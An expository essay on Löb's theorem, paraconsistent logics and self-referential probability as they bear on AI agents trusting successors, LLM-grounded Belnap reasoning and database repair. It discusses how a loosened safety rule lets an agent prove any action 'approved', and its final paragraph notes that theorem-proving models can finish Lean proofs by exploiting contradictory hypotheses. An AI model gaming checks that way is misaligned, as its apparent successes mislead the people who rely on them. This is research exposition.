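Write □A for "the theory can prove A". In 1955 the German mathematician Martin Löb proved the following about any theory with enough arithmetic:

If the theory proves "if □A then A", then it proves A.

Graham Priest explains in the journal Inference (2021) why this is surprising. If a theory's axioms are true, everything it proves is true, so every sentence of the form "if □A then A" is true. But the theory can prove such a sentence only if it can also prove A, and then the sentence adds nothing. If A is "1 = 0", for example, the sentence means that the theory is consistent, so a consistent theory cannot prove it.

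The proof uses three facts about provability:

- If the theory proves A, it also proves □A.
- The theory proves that if □(if A then B), then if □A then □B.
- The theory proves that if □A, then □□A.

Suppose the theory proves "if A is provable, then A". The diagonal lemma gives a sentence K that is equivalent to "if K is provable, then A".

1. K if and only if (if □K then A). (the choice of K)
2. If □K, then if □□K then □A. (from line 1, by the first two facts)
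3. If □K, then □□K. (the third fact)
4. If □K then □A. (from lines 2 and 3, by contraction)
5. If □K then A. (from line 4 and the supposition)
6. K. (from lines 5 and 1)
7. □K. (from line 6, by the first fact)
8. A. (from lines 5 and 7, by modus ponens)

This is Curry's argument with "provable" in place of "true". The Open Logic Project, a free logic textbook, introduces Löb's theorem with a version of Curry's paradox that "proves" that Santa Claus exists. Curry's argument proves everything because the T-schema supplies "if A is true, then A" for every A. By Löb's theorem, a theory of arithmetic supplies "if A is provable, then A" only for the sentences it can already prove.

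Löb's theorem settled the logician Leon Henkin's question of whether the sentence H, "H is provable", is itself provable. H is equivalent to □H, so the theory proves "if □H then H", and by Löb's theorem it also proves H. The truth-teller, "This sentence is true", looks much the same, but nothing determines its truth value.

### Why an agent can't trust an equally strong successor

Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove that the action is safe, and it wants to build a successor with the same rule and axioms. The parent can't check every proof in advance, because a useful successor should find plans the parent hasn't thought of. The parent needs a general guarantee that if the successor proves an action safe, the action is safe. By Löb's theorem, the parent can prove this guarantee for a particular action only if it can already prove that the action is safe.

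Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle. Much of the work on it came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group.

A parent can trust a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation is weaker than the one before. An agent might start with a hundred extra axioms, each stating that the system below it is trustworthy, and build a successor with ninety-nine. After a hundred generations, the extra axioms are gone, and the agent has no basis for trusting another successor. Starting with infinitely many levels doesn't help, because any descending sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps.

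Loosening the safety rule can be worse. Suppose the agent counts an action as "approved" if it is safe or if the agent can prove that it is approved. Then, if the agent can prove that an action is approved, it is approved. Löb's theorem lets the agent use this to prove that every action is approved, however dangerous.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found classical systems that partly avoid the obstacle. In one, an endless series of agents can each trust the next without becoming weaker. The trust depends on the condition that a given number does not encode a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory. The agent can prove this for each number but not for all numbers at once. As a side effect, it proves that some number does encode such a proof, so its theory is omega-inconsistent, like the theory of truth in Łukasiewicz logic.

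### A paraconsistent draft

Löb's proof uses modus ponens in several steps. LP lacks that rule, so a theory in LP might prove "if □A then A" for every A. *Paraconsistent Tiling Agents (Very Early Draft)* proposed this approach for self-trusting agents. An agent "tiles" if it builds successors that share its important properties. According to *Tiling Agents*, an index of posts on LessWrong, the account IAFF User 4 posted the draft on April 2, 2015, with a link to the text on GitHub. The account gives no real name.

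The comments below *Paraconsistent Tiling Agents* describe its main results but don't include the proofs. The theory, PA*, is arithmetic in LP with its own truth predicate and a T-schema that it can prove. One theorem, as a commenter understood it, is that PA* proves, in a single statement about all numbers, that if PA* can prove a number has some property, then the number has that property. A parent agent needs a general statement of this kind to trust a successor's proofs about actions the parent has not examined.

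Another commenter asked which step of Löb's proof fails. The author was not sure, but reasoned that some step must fail because the T-schema holds in LP without making the theory trivial. The author suggested that the failure might come from "If A and (if A then B), then B" or from how paraconsistent logic interacts with the logic of provability.

Priest's article gives a more definite answer for some related theories. Logicians have constructed axiomatic paraconsistent arithmetics that prove every truth about the ordinary numbers and also prove "if □A then A" for every A. Here "if" is the material conditional, "not □A or A", so modus ponens fails, and so does Löb's proof, which uses it. Nobody knows whether these theories prove Henkin's sentence.

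But the failure of modus ponens also makes the guarantee much less useful. Suppose a parent can prove "If my successor has proved this action safe, it is safe" and then learns that the successor has proved it. As in the example of the pump and the valve, LP does not let the parent infer that the action is safe. Minimally inconsistent LP would allow the inference, but the parent might have to withdraw the conclusion later.

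A better conditional is hard to find. When a commenter asked about extending LP with a different "if", the author replied that any extension would work unless it made the theory trivial, and warned that contraction would do so. The author thought the T-schema would hold for the conditional of the logic RM3, and probably for the one in the question. But both conditionals obey modus ponens and contraction. With either of them, "if C then 1 = 0" is f (false only) when C is t or b, and t when C is f, so Curry's sentence C cannot take any of the three values. The suggestion can work only if the T-schema excludes sentences that contain the new conditional, but an agent's plans contain many conditionals, such as "If I take this action, I will reach the goal."

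### Does a proof of success mean success?

One commenter's main question was whether an action reaches the goal when the agent can prove that it does. They pointed to the procrastination paradox, in which an agent has to press a button at some point but can wait a day if it proves that its successor will make sure the button gets pressed. If every agent fully trusts its successor's proofs, each can prove that someone will press the button later, so no agent ever presses it.

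The commenter asked whether PA* at least proves only truths for some simple class of sentences, and whether it does better than arithmetic with an added axiom stating that the whole system is consistent. In classical logic, that axiom makes the system inconsistent, so an agent that used it could prove that any action achieves anything. PA* avoids this if it isn't trivial, but it can still prove false statements about proofs. Let G be Gödel's sentence, "G is not provable", with "provable" referring to PA* itself:

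1. Not □G, or G. ("if □G then G", which PA* is supposed to prove for every sentence)
2. Not □G, or not □G. (because G says "not □G")
3. Not □G. (from line 2)
4. G. (because "not □G" is what G says)
5. □G. (because the theory has now proved G)

No step uses modus ponens for the material conditional, so the argument works in LP. The theory proves both that G is provable and that G isn't provable, and the second statement is false of the ordinary numbers. Priest reports the same result for the paraconsistent arithmetics he describes, which prove both Gödel's sentence and its negation. According to the draft, almost everything of interest in PA* is consistent. But a contradiction about what the system can prove is a serious problem for an agent that acts on proofs.

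The draft also considered an agent that proves both that an action reaches the goal and that it does not, and suggested that the agent could do something different "upon realizing the contradiction". The commenter objected that nothing in the formal system realizes anything. The agent acts as soon as it finds a proof that the action reaches the goal, and never checks for a proof of the opposite.

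The commenter then tried building the check into the rule, so that the agent would act only if it could prove this:

If I take the action, I reach the goal, and it is not the case that if I take the action, I fail to reach the goal.

They suspected that this would bring back the old difficulties, because it is hard to say "consistently" in a paraconsistent logic. The author thought the rule might work, since it requires only that the goal be "only true", a value that LP has, and that the T-schema would let a parent confirm such a proof by its successor. The author conceded that without the rule, agents would be willing to take actions they could prove would fail.

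LP's truth tables support the commenter. If "I take the action" is t and "I reach the goal" is b (both true and false), the material conditional makes both parts of the rule b. The whole rule is therefore designated and does not exclude the case it was meant to exclude. The second part also amounts to "I take the action and reach the goal", so the agent would have to prove that it will act before it could act. An expression that really meant "only true" would exclude the bad case, but it would also allow a new liar sentence.

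### Putting the intermediate value in the agent's confidence

The rival approach replaces the truth predicate with a symbol for the agent's own probabilities. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced this work by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. In the excerpt MIRI published, they object to theories in which the liar sentence is neither true nor false. They say that the languages of such theories cannot test whether a sentence is undefined, and that many ordinary self-referential statements also become undefined. They argue that intermediate probabilities are only a minor drawback, since people have to treat most meaningful claims as uncertain anyway.

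Let Pr(A) be the probability that the agent gives to the sentence A, and let Pr⟨A⟩ be the expression for that number in the agent's own language. The probabilities should be coherent, which means they come from spreading a total weight of 1 over complete interpretations of the language, each of which makes every sentence true or false. Pr(A) is the total weight of the interpretations in which A is true, so logical truths have probability 1 and contradictions 0.

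Ideally, the agent would know its own probabilities exactly, but the sentence G, now "My probability for G is below 1", rules this out:

- If Pr(G) is below 1, the agent is certain that it is below 1. That is what G says, so Pr(G) is 1.
- If Pr(G) is 1, the agent is certain that it is 1. G denies this, so Pr(G) is 0.

Christiano and his colleagues weaken the requirement slightly. For every sentence A and all rational numbers a and b:

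If a < Pr(A) < b, then Pr(a < Pr⟨A⟩ < b) = 1.

If the agent's probability for a sentence A, written Pr⟨A⟩, lies strictly between two numbers, the agent is certain that it does. It can therefore know the probability to any number of decimal places, but it may be mistaken about the exact value. Conversely, if the agent gives any positive probability to the claim that Pr⟨A⟩ is at least a and at most b, that claim is true.

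The first case in the argument about G still leads to a contradiction, so Pr(G) must be 1. But the second case no longer does. The agent is certain that Pr⟨G⟩ is above 0.9, above 0.99, and so on, but it does not have to be certain that Pr⟨G⟩ is exactly 1. Since it is certain of G, it is certain that its probability for G is less than 1. It therefore believes that this probability is infinitesimally less than 1, when it is actually exactly 1.

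Yudkowsky (2013), in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, uses the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." Any higher probability would make the agent certain that the sentence is false, and any lower one would make it certain that it is true, so the probability must be exactly 30%. The agent is sure that its probability is between 0.2999 and 0.30001, but it thinks there is a 30% chance that this probability is slightly below 0.3.

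The existence proof resembles the use of Brouwer's theorem for fuzzy truth values. It starts with any candidate set of probabilities and lists all the true statements that place one of them strictly between two rational numbers. It then collects the coherent sets of probabilities that give every statement on the list probability 1. Shizuo Kakutani's generalization of Brouwer's theorem guarantees that some candidate belongs to its own collection, but the proof does not provide a way to compute that candidate.

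### The cost of an infinitesimal mistake

The treatment of G closely resembles the proposal to give Restall's sentence a truth value infinitely close to 1. In that proposal the infinitesimal is part of the sentence's truth value, whereas here G is false and the infinitesimal appears only in the agent's beliefs about its own confidence. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, a commenter compared the principle to theories of truth with gluts, because the agent asserts more than is true. In another reply, someone agreed that there was "an infinitesimal glut/gap". The agent asserts too many claims of the form "my probability is less than x" and too few of the form "my probability is at least x", which keeps the two kinds from contradicting each other.

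If the agent's theory includes the usual facts about real numbers, the set of sentences it is certain of is also omega-inconsistent. The agent is certain that Pr⟨G⟩ is below 1, so it is certain that 1 − Pr⟨G⟩ is at least 1/n for some positive whole number n. Yet for each particular n, it is certain that 1 − Pr⟨G⟩ is less than 1/n. Restall's result about Łukasiewicz logic has the same form.

This violates a requirement that the logician Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964. The probability that some number has a property should be the limit of the probabilities that one of the first n numbers has it. Here that limit is 0, but the agent gives probability 1 to the claim that some number has the property. But *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) shows that no computer program can produce, even by successive approximation, probabilities that meet this requirement and treat arithmetic as being about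 the ordinary numbers. Such probabilities would give every arithmetical truth probability 1 and every falsehood 0, so defining them within arithmetic would define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

An agent that knows its own probabilities almost exactly can still make bad decisions. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post gave the example of a bet on the sentence "My probability for this sentence is below 0.1", which gets probability 0.1. Option A pays 10 if the sentence is false and nothing if it is true, so it is worth 9 on average. Option B always pays 5. An agent can satisfy the reflection principle and still choose B. If it is certain that it won't choose A, it believes that its probability for choosing A is infinitesimal, and the principle hardly restricts what it believes would happen if it chose A. It can consistently believe that the sentence would then probably be true,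 which makes A look worse than B. Another commenter had run into similar problems and concluded that the principle was too weak for this kind of decision theory.

### Trusting one's own probabilities

Yudkowsky acknowledged in his post that the Löbian obstacle remained, since nobody had worked out how a self-modifying agent would use the theory. An agent can satisfy the principle without believing that it does. If it were certain that it did, and also believed that its probabilities were coherent, the sentence G would produce a contradiction. The agent is certain that Pr⟨G⟩ is below 1. It applies the principle to its own beliefs and infers that it is certain of this claim. The claim is equivalent to G, so the agent also infers that Pr⟨G⟩ is 1.

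*Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves a stronger result. If an agent's probabilities are coherent and satisfy the principle, the agent must assign probability 0 to the claim that they have both properties. The post grew out of a plan to give that claim a small positive probability and then strengthen the agent's self-trust by repeatedly updating on it. The plan fails because updating cannot raise a probability from 0.

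A more modest form of trust may be enough. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) considers the principle that whatever a theory can prove has probability 1. This is weaker than the guarantee that Löb's theorem forbids, because a sentence can have probability 1 without being true, as G illustrates. The paper therefore suggests that a theory should be able to include the principle consistently. A parent using this principle could say that it will be certain of whatever its successor proves, without saying that whatever its successor proves is true.

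*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents would preserve their properties, but the paper sketches preservation results for agents that choose the action with the highest expected utility. These agents need only a good enough expectation of how a successor's choices will turn out, not a proof that its every action is safe.

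### A market that prices sentences about its own prices

Logical induction makes self-referential probabilities computable by requiring them to be right only in the long run. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a program that publishes a price between 0 and 1 for various sentences each day. A share in a sentence pays 1 if the sentence turns out to be true, so the price works as a probability. The program sets prices so that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

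For each day n, the sentence "The price of this sentence on day n is less than 0.8" is true or false once the program has published that day's price. *Logical Induction* proves that the day-n prices of these sentences converge to 0.8 as n grows, and that the same holds for other thresholds. If the price kept falling to 0.75, the sentence would be true each time, and a trader who bought a share each time would make 0.25 per share. If it kept rising to 0.85, the sentence would be false each time, and a trader could profit by selling. The prices have to approach the threshold to prevent unlimited profits.

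The theory requires trading strategies to depend continuously on prices, so a trader can't buy just below 0.8 and stop at exactly 0.8, but has to buy gradually less as the price rises. The market can then settle at a price extremely close to 0.8, where buying and selling balance. Continuity also gives the liar sentence a consistent value in Łukasiewicz logic, and in both cases it works by ruling out perfectly sharp distinctions.

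The prices are slightly under the 0.8 threshold on some days and slightly over it on others. The proportion of true sentences repeatedly comes close to 0.8, and no efficient strategy can find a pattern in the errors showing that the price is too high or too low. A price of 0.8 is therefore a reasonable degree of confidence in each day's sentence, although no sentence is 80% true. *Logical Induction* compares the case with a threshold of 0.5 to the "unexpected hanging", in which a judge tells a prisoner that he will be hanged on a day he does not expect.

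Another theorem covers the program's beliefs about its own prices. If a price is inside a given range by some margin, the program becomes nearly certain over time that it is in that range. This is similar to the reflection principle of Christiano and his colleagues, but a computer can carry it out. According to the LessWrong page *Löb's Theorem*, the Löbian obstacle was a major focus at MIRI from around 2011 to 2016 and became much less important after the invention of logical induction.

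Logical induction works well as an account of how an agent could assign probabilities to sentences about itself, but it is an incomplete solution to the liar paradox. It replaces the liar with a related sentence about a price, which causes less trouble because it has an ordinary truth value that anyone can find by running the program. The original liar is about truth, and the program's language cannot contain a classical truth predicate for all of its own sentences.

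### Uncertain meanings or degrees of truth

AI researchers have argued online about whether an agent that uses Bayesian reasoning also needs degrees of truth. Such an agent gives probabilities to sentences that are each true or false, and updates those probabilities as evidence comes in.

A critic of the Bayesian view argued that many sentences are not simply true or false. "The box is large" is vague, and "The store is 500 meters away" may be only roughly true. The answer to "Is there water in the refrigerator?" can be "yes" because there is water in the cells of an eggplant. The critic proposed truth values between 0 and 1 for such cases.

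A defender of the Bayesian view replied that a single number leaves out the most useful information. If the store is 520 meters away, the error is 20 meters, not some fraction of truth. The question about water has several possible meanings, and a Bayesian agent can assign each one a probability of being what the speaker intended.

The critic answered that there may be no intended meaning to discover. Suppose a friend says that humanity will be extinct in a hundred years, but has never considered the possibility that everyone will have been uploaded to a computer or frozen for later revival. Then nothing in the friend's mind settles whether the statement covers those cases. The defender replied that a Bayesian model can include quantities that remain uncertain even when the agent knows every physical fact, and that these quantities can still help with prediction.

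This reply shows that a Bayesian agent can function without degrees of truth, but it uses "uncertainty" in an unusually broad sense. A probability of 0.5 normally means that there is something to find out. If learning every physical fact would leave the probability unchanged, it seems closer to a degree of truth, like the half-Irish mother's 0.5, than to a forecast.

The critic's own best example is also a problem for ordinary fuzzy logic. "The Earth is a sphere" is nearly true, and it is exactly true that every point on a sphere's surface is equally far from its center. In Łukasiewicz logic, "Every point on the Earth's surface is equally far from its center" must then be at least as true as "The Earth is a sphere". But it seems much less true, because it implies there are no mountains. The critic concluded that we should grade whole models of the world, rather than individual sentences,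 by how close they are to the truth. They did not recommend adopting fuzzy logic wholesale, and admitted that nobody knows how to define the grades.

Another participant defended degrees of truth with an argument from self-reference. We normally judge beliefs by comparing them with the truth. If an agent does this for its own beliefs, in the language it thinks in, it needs a truth predicate for that language. The liar paradox rules out a classical truth predicate, and one based on Łukasiewicz logic is a plausible replacement. Someone who replied accepted that self-reference requires fuzzy truth values "in some sense" but expected the result to look basically Bayesian, as logical induction does.

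The argument from self-reference is stronger than the one from vagueness, because uncertainty about what a speaker meant can't explain the liar paradox. However, an agent can do a lot of self-assessment without the word "true". To score a forecast, it only needs to record that it gave rain a probability of 0.8 and that it rained. It needs a truth predicate for general claims, such as "Some of the things I am certain of are false." An agent that satisfies the reflection principle can't express that claim about its whole language, even though the claim is correct: the agent is certain of "My probability for this sentence is below 1", and that certainty makes the sentence false.

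### Believing a paradoxical sentence

In *Paradox and Belief*, Caie (2011) asks what a rational agent should believe about the liar sentence if that sentence has a non-classical truth value. He starts from the claim that plausible rules for belief are inconsistent in classical logic. Let D be the sentence "I do not believe D", and consider an agent that never believes both a sentence and its negation, and always knows what it believes.

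- If the agent believes D, it believes that it believes D. But that is the negation of D, so it believes D and its negation.
- If it does not believe D, it believes that it does not. But that is what D says, so it believes D.

Classical logic implies that the agent either believes D or doesn't, so no agent can follow these rules. A similar paradox arises for degrees of confidence. Christiano and his colleagues respond by giving up perfect self-knowledge. Caie argues that anyone who already rejects classical logic because of the liar can instead keep the rules and allow statements about belief to be non-classical too. A theorist who believes in gaps can refuse to accept that the agent either believes D or doesn't, while one who believes in gluts can say that it both does and doesn't.

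Caie argues that the sentence "The agent believes the liar" should have the same truth value as the liar itself. If the liar is both true and false, then the sentence about the agent's belief should be both as well. People usually assume instead that someone who takes the liar to be neither true nor false should reject it, and that someone who takes it to be both should accept it. Caie argues that these answers bring the paradoxes of belief back in a form that the non-classical logics can't solve.

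This is a problem for Priest, who uses rejection to exclude a sentence on the grounds that nobody can accept and reject the same sentence at once. If a rational agent both believes and does not believe the liar sentence, accepting and rejecting are no longer distinct enough for rejection to exclude a sentence.

*How to Express Self-Referential Probability* extends Kripke's non-classical construction to degrees of confidence, so that it covers sentences about their own probabilities. Some of these sentences never get a definite probability. The theory may establish only that the probability lies between 0 and 1 inclusive, much as Kripke's theory leaves the liar sentence without a truth value.

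Whether an agent's beliefs could be non-classical depends on what beliefs are. Caie distinguishes an atomistic view, on which each belief is a separate mental state with its own content, from a holistic view, on which an agent has one overall state that divides the ways the world could be. He thinks non-classical belief fits the holistic view naturally but may be incompatible with the atomistic one. A program that stores its beliefs as a list of sentences fits the atomistic view, and the liar sentence is either on that list or not, whatever truth value the program's logic gives it.

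## Systems built to reason from contradictory information

A program that collects claims from several people or databases will eventually store both a claim and its denial. This contradiction comes from the data, not from self-reference. The practical question is whether using a paraconsistent logic works better than correcting the data and reasoning classically, or discarding the contradictory claims.

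### Belnap's question-answering computer

In 1977, Nuel Belnap argued for four truth values by considering a computer that answers questions using claims from several sources. Each source labels a claim true or false, and the computer keeps both labels if the sources disagree. Omori and Wansing (2019) explain in *New Essays on Belnap-Dunn Logic* that the four values record what the sources have told the computer: only that a claim is true (t), only that it is false (f), both (b), or nothing (n). A value of t does not mean that the sources are right. The logic based on these values is called First Degree Entailment (FDE).

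Suppose a hospital's computer has these reports about a patient:

| Claim | Clinic | Pharmacy | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient is allergic to penicillin. | true | false | b |
| The patient takes warfarin. | no report | true | t |
| The patient is diabetic. | no report | no report | n |

If a doctor asks whether the patient is diabetic, a classical program that accepts both reports about penicillin can prove both yes and no. Belnap's computer answers that it doesn't know. If the doctor asks whether the patient is allergic to penicillin and takes warfarin, the value is b, because a report supports each part and the pharmacy's report about penicillin counts against the whole claim.

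The computer gives a less helpful answer to "Is the patient allergic to penicillin or diabetic?" In FDE, there is evidence against an "or" claim only if there is evidence against both parts. Nobody has reported that the patient is not diabetic, so the claim has the value t and the computer answers with a plain yes, even though the only support for this answer is the clinic's disputed report. A practical program would therefore have to show both an answer's value and the reports it depends on.

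FDE, like LP, lacks disjunctive syllogism. J. Michael Dunn, who devised the separate rules for truth and falsity, used to teach the classical argument for explosion by telling students that one of p and q is true, and that "not p" means p is not the true one. In a 1969 talk that Omori and Wansing first published, he remembers a student calling out, "But p was the true one – look again at your assumption." Dunn thought the student was right. He believed that people often suppose or assert contradictory things and that a logic should cover those cases, though he did not believe that any sentence is in fact both true and false.

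One variant of FDE recovers disjunctive syllogism by making t the only designated value, so the computer reasons only from undisputed claims. If "The patient takes warfarin or aspirin" is t and "The patient takes warfarin" is f, then "The patient takes aspirin" must be t. Explosion also becomes valid, but as in Łukasiewicz logic, its premises can never all be designated. However, a new report can make an undisputed claim disputed and so remove the basis for an earlier conclusion. In ordinary FDE, new reports can add evidence against a conclusion but never remove the evidence for it.

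The logician Arnon Avron, quoted in Slater's *paraconsistent logic and computer science* (2007), gives a good reason for wanting a paraconsistent logic even if every contradiction is a mistake. Restoring consistency reliably can take time, and a database has to keep answering questions in the meantime. According to *Relevance Logic in Computer Science*, Shapiro and Wand made a related proposal in 1976, one of the first suggestions that a relevant logic would suit question-answering programs.

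Four values are enough only for a single computer whose sources each answer "true" or "false", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Truth Values*. If the sources are themselves computers of Belnap's kind, one might report "both" while another reports "only true". Recording every combination of the four possible reports takes sixteen values. In *How a computer might think*, Basu (2026) instead adds a fifth value to the original four, for claims whose truth cannot be known.

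### A language model as the source

Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, built a version of Belnap's computer that gets its truth values from a language model. The paper extends one they published in 2025. Most earlier combinations of language models and logic either ask the model to do the reasoning or have it translate a problem into formulas for a separate program. Here the program does the reasoning, and consults the model only about basic claims such as "Valium is a sedative":

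1. The program asks the model to verify the claim and to finish with either VERIFIED or CANNOT VERIFY.
2. In a separate request, it asks the model to refute the claim and to finish with either REFUTED or CANNOT REFUTE.
3. It makes each request three times and takes the majority answer.
4. It stores the pair of answers and uses that pair whenever the claim comes up again.

The pairs correspond to Belnap's values:

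| | Model can refute | Model cannot refute |
|---|---|---|
| **Model can verify** | both (b) | true only (t) |
| **Model cannot verify** | false only (f) | neither (n) |

In one example, the model can neither verify nor refute the claim that America was discovered in 1492, because people disagree about who discovered America.

The logic, a relative of FDE called AC, also allows for a request that fails, for example because the connection times out. A failure makes every compound containing the claim undefined. If A is true and the request about B fails, "A or B" is undefined, so A does not entail "A or B". AC therefore blocks this step of the classical argument for explosion, as well as the disjunctive syllogism that follows it. None of the 14,400 evaluations in the tests below failed in this way, so the program needed only Belnap's four values.

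### What the soundness and completeness theorems cover

AC already had proof rules that logicians knew to be sound and complete. Soundness means that any conclusion the rules derive from premises is true under every assignment of values that makes those premises true. Completeness means that the rules can derive every conclusion that is true under all those assignments. Allen and colleagues prove that both properties still hold when a language model supplies the values.

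An ordinary assignment in AC only has to give each basic claim exactly one pair of values. The model's answers do this once the program has stored them, and any ordinary assignment could arise as a set of stored answers. The two kinds of assignment therefore make the same arguments valid, so the existing theorems apply to both.

The program must store the model's answers, because the model might verify a claim in one step of a proof and fail to verify it in the next. But the theorems do not depend on how the program got the answers, so its reasoning would be just as sound and complete if it stored the results of coin tosses. The theorems cover only the steps from basic claims to conclusions, not the accuracy of the basic claims. They also assume that the model interprets each claim the way the program uses it. A model can judge "Addictive(valium)", for instance, but has no information about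 "Addictive(compound7)".

### How accurate the values were

In May 2025, Allen and colleagues tested the method on two sets of 400 questions with proposed answers. One set came from GPQA, a collection of graduate-level science questions, and the other from SimpleQA, which covers general facts. Half of the proposed answers in each set were correct. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and a smaller model from each of the same companies. Newer models have since replaced all six, so the rates don't describe current models.

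For comparison, the same models simply judged each answer true or false. Asking for verification and refutation separately raised macro F1, which averages performance on correct and incorrect answers and is 1 for a perfect judge, by 0.062 on average. It reduced coverage, the proportion of answers that received a verdict, by 0.456, because the method gives no verdict when the result is "both" or "neither". The method also took about twice as much time and text.

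On SimpleQA, the two-question method raised the larger models' score from 0.657 to 0.736, but they gave a verdict on only 58% of the answers. If we treat the score as roughly the proportion of correct verdicts, the simple method would get about 263 of 400 right and 137 wrong. The two-question method would get about 172 right and 62 wrong, and leave 166 undecided. That is a good trade if a mistake does much more harm than referring a question to a person.

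However, almost any judge looks better if it can skip hard questions. The simple method had to answer nearly everything, so the comparison doesn't show that asking two separate questions finds hard cases better than, say, asking the same question several times and abstaining when the answers differ.

The models both verified and refuted about 30% of the claims. Allen and colleagues take these cases to reflect real contradictions in what the models know. But the rates depended heavily on the wording of the request, as these results for SimpleQA show:

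| Model | Both verified and refuted, short request | Both verified and refuted, step-by-step request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.2% | 24.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 3.5% | 14.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.8% | 43.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12.5% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o | 5.8% | 56.0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 14.5% | 62.0% |

With the short requests, the model only has to say whether the answer is correct, or whether it can refute the answer. The step-by-step request for verification includes the line "Your goal is not to find fault", while the one for refutation includes an instruction to build a case against the answer. A model that follows both instructions will often argue for each side, whatever it knows about the question, so the instructions probably cause many of the contradictions.

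The differences between model families also depend partly on the kind of request. With the step-by-step requests, the two GPT models answered "both" for 59% of the claims and "neither" for almost none, while the two Claude models answered "both" for 20% and "neither" for 30%. With the short requests, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered "both" almost equally often. The Claude models answered "neither" more often than the GPT models with both kinds of request. The rate of "both" answers also varied by subject. With the step-by-step requests, it averaged 64% across the models for claims about video games and 36% for claims about history.

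### Ninety-two conflicts in a medication database

Allen and colleagues also wrote a small medical database to test the whole system. It contained 28 general rules and 200 facts about particular drugs. Some of the rules were deliberately wrong, such as "Every benzodiazepine is non-addictive".

From this rule and the fact that Valium is a benzodiazepine, the program inferred that Valium is non-addictive. It then queried GPT-4o, which could refute the conclusion but not verify it. The program kept its own conclusion and recorded the refutation beside it, so the claim became a glut, with evidence on both sides. This glut came from a conflict between GPT-4o's answer and the database, whereas those in the accuracy tests came from contradictions within GPT-4o's own answers.

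The program inferred 712 new statements and found 92 gluts. Twenty-five of the gluts came from concluding that opioids are non-addictive, one for each opioid, and eleven came from concluding that beta-blockers are safe for people with asthma. It also found two gaps, including the claim that aspirin is safe for the heart, which GPT-4o could neither verify nor refute. The inferences took six thousandths of a second, but the whole run took almost thirteen minutes, most of it spent waiting for the language model.

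The contradictions did not spread to unrelated statements, and the program reported that the database was still satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of values makes all its statements true. A database like this one is always satisfiable, because giving every basic claim the value b makes all the facts, rules and refutations true. The check confirms that the program follows its logic, but doesn't measure how useful the remaining conclusions are.

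Rejecting explosion prevents the program from inferring unrelated claims such as 1 = 0, but a contradiction can still affect related conclusions. Suppose the database also had the rule "Every non-addictive drug is safe for long-term use". The program applies a rule whenever there is evidence for its condition, even if there is also evidence against it. It would therefore infer that Valium is safe for long-term use, even though it has already flagged the claim that Valium is non-addictive.

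The list of gluts is the most useful output. The original database contained no logical contradiction, so a program that looked only for contradictions would have found nothing wrong. Comparing the database's conclusions with an outside source exposed the bad rules. A fuller test would use a real database and count both the errors the language model missed and the correct conclusions it wrongly disputed.

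It is less clear how much the paraconsistent logic contributed. The program stores "there is evidence that Valium is non-addictive" and "there is evidence against it" as separate facts, which are consistent in classical logic. Allen and colleagues note that such a translation turns questions about validity in AC into questions in classical logic with little extra work. A classical program with separate columns for evidence for and against each claim could therefore produce the same list. Allen and colleagues leave a direct comparison between classical and paraconsistent reasoning for future work.

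### Repairing the data

The usual alternative is to remove the contradictions and then use classical logic. *Dealing with Inconsistency for Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (Nentidis, Akasiadis and colleagues, 2025) reviews the methods for knowledge graphs, which store facts as labeled links between things and add general rules about them. Companies often build these graphs by extracting facts automatically from text or merging existing collections, and both processes introduce contradictions.

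In their example, Bob is a person and Robby is a robot. Under the rules, robots are equipment, nothing is both equipment and a person, and anything that belongs to something is equipment whose owner is a person. A faulty extraction then adds "Bob belongs to Robby". This makes Bob also equipment and Robby also a person, so the graph is inconsistent.

A repair is a consistent version of the graph that changes as little as possible. If we keep the rules and allow only deletions, there are two ways to resolve this conflict:

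- Delete "Bob belongs to Robby".
- Delete "Bob is a person" and "Robby is a robot". The remaining fact and the rules then imply that Bob is a piece of equipment and that Robby is the person who owns him.

The second repair is absurd, but it is minimal in the sense that restoring either deleted fact would bring back a contradiction. Logic alone does not exclude it. A program needs a way to rank repairs. It could prefer the one with the fewest deletions, which gives the right answer here, or rank the sources by reliability. A more cautious program would accept only what follows from every repair. It would then draw no conclusion about who belongs to whom, but could still use classical logic, including disjunctive syllogism, for everything else.

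Finding the contradictions is often the hard part. Exact methods search for every minimal set of conflicting statements, and Nentidis and colleagues report that these methods do not scale to large graphs when the rule language is expressive. One faster method examines the facts about each individual separately. Suppose the graph stated instead that Bobby belongs to Robby and that Bob and Bobby are the same individual. The method would still find that Robby is both a robot and a person, but it would miss the conflict about Bob, because the facts that make him a person and those that make him equipment would be listed under different names. Another method trains a classifier to predict whether a collection of facts is consistent. The classifier was right in up to 96% of cases on some datasets, but its prediction does not guarantee that a repaired graph is consistent.

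A hospital could also combine the two policies, as Avron's argument suggests, and tolerate each conflict only until someone repairs it. The repair might be quick, since correcting one rule about opioids would remove 25 of the 92 gluts in the medication example. But if nobody looks at the list of conflicts, the program will go on using the bad rule.

### Rejecting contradictory hypotheses

Developers who train language models to prove theorems often choose a third policy and discard contradictory material. Their models write proofs for proof assistants such as Lean, which checks every step. Lean's logic includes explosion, so if a problem's assumptions contradict each other, a model can complete the proof by deriving the contradiction, without doing the intended mathematics.

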